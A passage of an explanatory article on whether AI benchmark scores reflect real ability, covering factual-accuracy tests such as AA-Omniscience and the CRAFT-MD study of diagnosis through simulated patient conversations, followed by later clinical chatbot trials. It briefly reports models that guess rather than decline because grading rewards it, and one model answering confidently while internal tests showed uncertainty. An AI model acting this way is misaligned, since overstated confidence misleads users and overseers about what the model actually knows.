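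The other common reply is search, since a model that can look up a birthday doesn't have to remember it. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, search tools improved results on Google's factuality test, but they also introduce new errors. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. When a search finds nothing, a model trained under the usual grading still gains by guessing.

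### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by the company Artificial Analysis, of 6,000 difficult questions in 42 subjects, from law to software. Models can't use search and are told to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a model that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above that. General ability was a poor guide to reliability. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model without reasoning training, beat the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking.

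Scores have risen a lot since then. The table combines the original results with two later sets from Artificial Analysis, one from its *AA-Omniscience* page earlier in 2026 and one from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision launched in October. Several of the percentages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 |
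| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier in 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026 (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 54 |

The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so it doesn't explain the improvement. Leaked questions probably don't either, as models did about equally well on public and private questions. The two newest models again differ in how readily they answer. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors because it declines or only partly answers over a third of the questions.

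Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to confuse with OpenAI's. It counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to get right, so GPT-5 had a rate of 81% even though it answered 49% of all questions wrong. In one set of Artificial Analysis results, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. It probably knew few of the answers, but it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

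Results closer to the original tests point the same way. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on Google's revised version of SimpleQA, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the model's system card. It therefore got at most 29.8% wrong, compared with 51% for o3 on the original set.

Some new models still make more factual errors than their predecessors. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations* reports that, on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, much as o3 had done after o1. It also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while tests indicated that the model was unsure.

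"Getting worse" was therefore a fair description of o3 compared with o1, but of only a few releases from one company, not a trend. "Here to stay" has held up better, since even the best of these models still gets about one in twenty difficult questions wrong without search. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that the rate couldn't fall much, because the share of wrong answers from the leading model on this test fell from 31% to 5% in about a year.

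## Exam scores and conversations with patients

Medical exam questions list facts that a doctor would normally have to ask for. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured how much this matters for LLMs. GPT-4 was right 82% of the time when it read a written case and chose from four diagnoses, but 26% of the time when it had to question a simulated patient and name the disease without options.

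Hsu may have covered this study for New Scientist in January 2025, but that is unconfirmed. The study belongs here because it tests the same kind of claim that appears in the other two stories, that a score shows what a system can do.

### How the test works

The researchers built their test, CRAFT-MD, from 2,000 written cases. Of these, 1,800 came from a collection of US medical licensing questions and covered 12 specialties. The other 200 were on skin diseases. Half of those came from a public question bank, and three dermatologists wrote the rest for the study.

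One LLM plays the doctor and another AI agent plays the patient. The patient agent receives the written case and instructions to answer in everyday language, one sentence at a time, without volunteering information or inventing symptoms. The doctor model asks one question at a time until it is confident of a diagnosis. The researchers ran every case five times with each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and the small open models Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b.

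GPT-4 also graded the answers given without options. It gave no credit for a reply that named several diagnoses or none. It marked answers broader than the key as right and narrower ones as wrong, so "lymphoma" was correct if the key was "Hodgkin's lymphoma". Its grades matched a dermatologist's about 93% of the time, and the errors are too few to explain the large differences between formats.

### Where the information goes

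The paper illustrates the method with a 55-year-old man in intensive care who has suddenly developed a blistering rash. The written case mentions bowel surgery, sepsis, fevers, respiratory failure, tight wrapping in blankets, and blisters that stayed intact under a light touch but broke under more pressure. The diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a heat rash caused by blocked sweat ducts. In the multiple-choice format, a model has all these details and only needs to pick the best fit from four names, but without options it has to produce the name itself.

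In conversation, the patient first mentions only a sudden rash with blisters on his chest and arms. In answer to the model's questions, he gives his age and sex and says that he has been in hospital and hasn't been exposed to any new substances. The excerpt printed in the paper doesn't include the fevers, the blankets or the pressure test. The model still reaches the right diagnosis, perhaps helped by exchanges not shown.

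The patient could have mentioned the fevers if the model had asked, but a doctor would touch the blisters to learn how they respond to pressure. The researchers told the models to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but not about examination findings. Some of the accuracy lost in conversation was therefore probably due to the missing examination rather than poor questioning. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, which applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board questions, supports this explanation. Accuracy again fell in conversation, but it improved when the system gave models structured access to clinical data.

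### The scores in each format

Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct with four options, followed by the percentage correct without them.

| What the model receives | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-v2-7b | LLaMA-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0 / 48.6 | 65.7 / 37.5 | 63.7 / 22.2 | 39.5 / 16.9 |
| Conversation | 62.7 / 26.4 | 46.7 / 16.9 | 42.6 / 6.6 | 31.9 / 6.6 |
| Conversation rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9 / 27.2 | 50.7 / 17.4 | 51.3 / 5.6 | 33.5 / 8.1 |
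| Patient's first statement only | 52.0 / 13.3 | 43.5 / 12.3 | 44.8 / 5.6 | 30.4 / 6.5 |

GPT-4's score fell from 82.0% to 26.4% when the answer options were removed and a conversation replaced the written case. Removing the options had the larger effect. It lowered the score by 33.4 points, and switching to a conversation lowered it by another 22.2. In the reverse order, the conversation lowered the score by 19.3 points and removing the options lowered it by another 36.3.

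Lucky guesses explain only roughly 6 of the 33 points that the answer options added to GPT-4's score. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, which would mean it knew the answer in about 76% of the written cases. Recognising a diagnosis in a list is also easier than thinking of it, and some of the questions were flawed because more than one diagnosis fitted the facts once the options were removed.

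Asking questions raised GPT-4's accuracy without answer options from 13.3% on the patient's first statement to 26.4% after a full conversation. Dermatologists reviewed 45 of its conversations about skin cases and found that it gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of them. But it stopped with enough information to single out one most likely diagnosis in only 53%.

Johri and colleagues suspected that models also struggle to combine facts scattered across a conversation, so they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the patient's answers as a single paragraph. This recovered about 4 of the 19 points that GPT-4 had lost in the multiple-choice format, and made no significant difference when there were no answer options. For GPT-4, at least, the main problem seems to have been that it never obtained some of the information.

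### Exam scores as evidence of clinical skill

The differences between models are more revealing than GPT-4's drop. Mistral-v2-7b came within two points of GPT-3.5 in the exam format, but was right less than half as often in conversation without options. It scored 19.6 points higher than the first version of Mistral in the exam format but 1.5 points lower in open conversation, so its better exam result did not come with a better ability to diagnose by asking questions.

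GPT-4 had the highest score in all eight formats, so its exam score carried some information about how it would do elsewhere. Riemer and Peter (2026) therefore go too far, for these results, when they argue in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that a test designed for people measures only an AI's performance on the test itself. The exam tests medical knowledge reasonably well, but it has poor construct validity as a test of whether a model can find out what it needs to know.

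### Limits of the study

The simulated patient could have raised or lowered the scores. It almost always answered accurately when the case contained the answer, and it used technical language in only 7% of the conversations that dermatologists checked. Many real patients are less reliable. But when a model asked about something the case didn't mention, the simulated patient sometimes denied having the symptom, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the models look worse than they were.

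The study had no matched group of doctors. One dermatologist scored 86% on written skin cases with answer options, and another scored 87% without them, which suggests that a specialist can do about as well without the options. But no doctor questioned the simulated patient, so nobody knows how much a doctor's accuracy would have fallen when the patient gave one-sentence answers and couldn't be examined.

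*ClinDEF* (2025), which introduces a rival test, criticises CRAFT-MD and similar benchmarks as small, static and vulnerable to contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test cases during training. If GPT-4 had seen them, this would probably have raised its scores most on the written versions and exaggerated the drop. The CRAFT-MD researchers gave GPT-4 the first half of each case and asked it to write the second half. They found no close matches, although this method can miss leaks. The 100 newly written skin cases are better evidence, and they showed the same drop from written case to conversation.

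The models were also old by the time the study appeared. The versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 dated from November 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

### Systems designed to interview patients

Later studies have tested conversational systems with real patients, with much better results. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults chat by text with Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE uses Gemini 2.5 Pro without additional medical training. It keeps a running summary of the patient, the likely diagnoses and the gaps in its information, and uses these to choose its next question. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

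Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers took the final diagnoses from the patients' records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the primary care doctors' lists. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's.

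The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks because the doctors received AMIE's conversation and suggested diagnoses before seeing the patient, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it. AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnosis in the records. The trial excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE. It still shows that an LLM can take a useful history from real patients, at least at a well-staffed clinic with a doctor watching.

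*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, compared different ways of running the conversation. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots based on Gemini. One let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked standard history-taking questions from medical training, and the other two chose their own questions.

The researchers checked the chatbots' answers against the diagnoses participants said clinicians had given them. A correct diagnosis appeared in the top five about 78% of the time with the standard questions and 72% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The four versions that interviewed users were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led version. The system did nearly as well on 1,509 people from a general US survey panel, so the result isn't limited to people who wear fitness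 trackers.

For 517 cases, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists, which were significantly less accurate than the AI's. The AI's advantage was largest where the clinicians had little confidence in their answers. But the clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so the result shows that the AI is good at interpreting a transcript and doesn't show that it is better than a consultation. Some participants had also reported their diagnosis before the chat, and people who know what they have may describe it in more textbook terms.

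These top-five scores aren't comparable with the 26% in CRAFT-MD, which required a single answer. The comparison within SymptomAI is more informative because it varied how the conversation worked but kept the same family of models and the same kind of user.

Google's health app has since hosted a randomised study of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's visit, offered to 5,960 US adults. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated structured agents as more comprehensive than a minimally prompted chatbot and similarly safe. Participants who used the structured agents were also more likely to feel prepared. These outcomes are useful but don't show whether anyone got a better diagnosis.

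### People who use ordinary chatbots

Chatbots do much worse when users have to know what to tell them. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots in an Oxford-led study identified medical problems with about 95% accuracy when researchers tested them directly, but less than 35% when volunteers from the public had to convey the details, and the volunteers would have done better with a Google search. Breda and colleagues blame the drop largely on incomplete or misleading descriptions. The researchers concluded in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbots are more like secretaries than physicians and aren't ready to direct patients to the right level of care.

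One of their questions was why people fail when they use these tools. A doctor writing in BMJ Future Health (2026) doubted that the users were failing, since sorting through vague and conflicting symptoms is part of a doctor's job. The SymptomAI results support this view, because ordinary users got considerably more accurate answers when the chatbot took over the questioning.

Poor descriptions can't explain every failure, though. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes how OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and invited users to upload their medical records. Marcus's *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice* cites a structured test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For someone deciding whether to go to hospital, getting the urgency right matters more than whether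 the chatbot can name the disease.

Results are also mixed when studies give models the facts directly. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study that revealed 29 standard cases to 21 models in stages. The models often had trouble listing the possible diagnoses. *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026), in the Indian magazine The Week, reports that the models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. By contrast, Harvard Medical School's *AIM in the News* reports that an LLM outperformed physicians on published cases and real emergency-room data. Neither study required the AI to interview a patient, so even the favourable one doesn't answer CRAFT-MD's main question.

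### Whether the finding still holds

LLMs probably still diagnose less accurately from a conversation than from a complete written case, because a conversation rarely brings out everything a case writer would include. The size of the gap is unknown for the leading models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of CRAFT-MD on them, and the newest systems in these studies are already well behind them.

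The broader conclusion that chatbots can't diagnose patients by talking with them no longer holds. AMIE did it reasonably well under supervision, and SymptomAI's interviewers did it with many people, using an older and cheaper model. The evidence is still poor for the most common situation, where a person types a few symptoms into a general chatbot and it answers without asking for more. Newer models may well ask better questions unprompted, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do.
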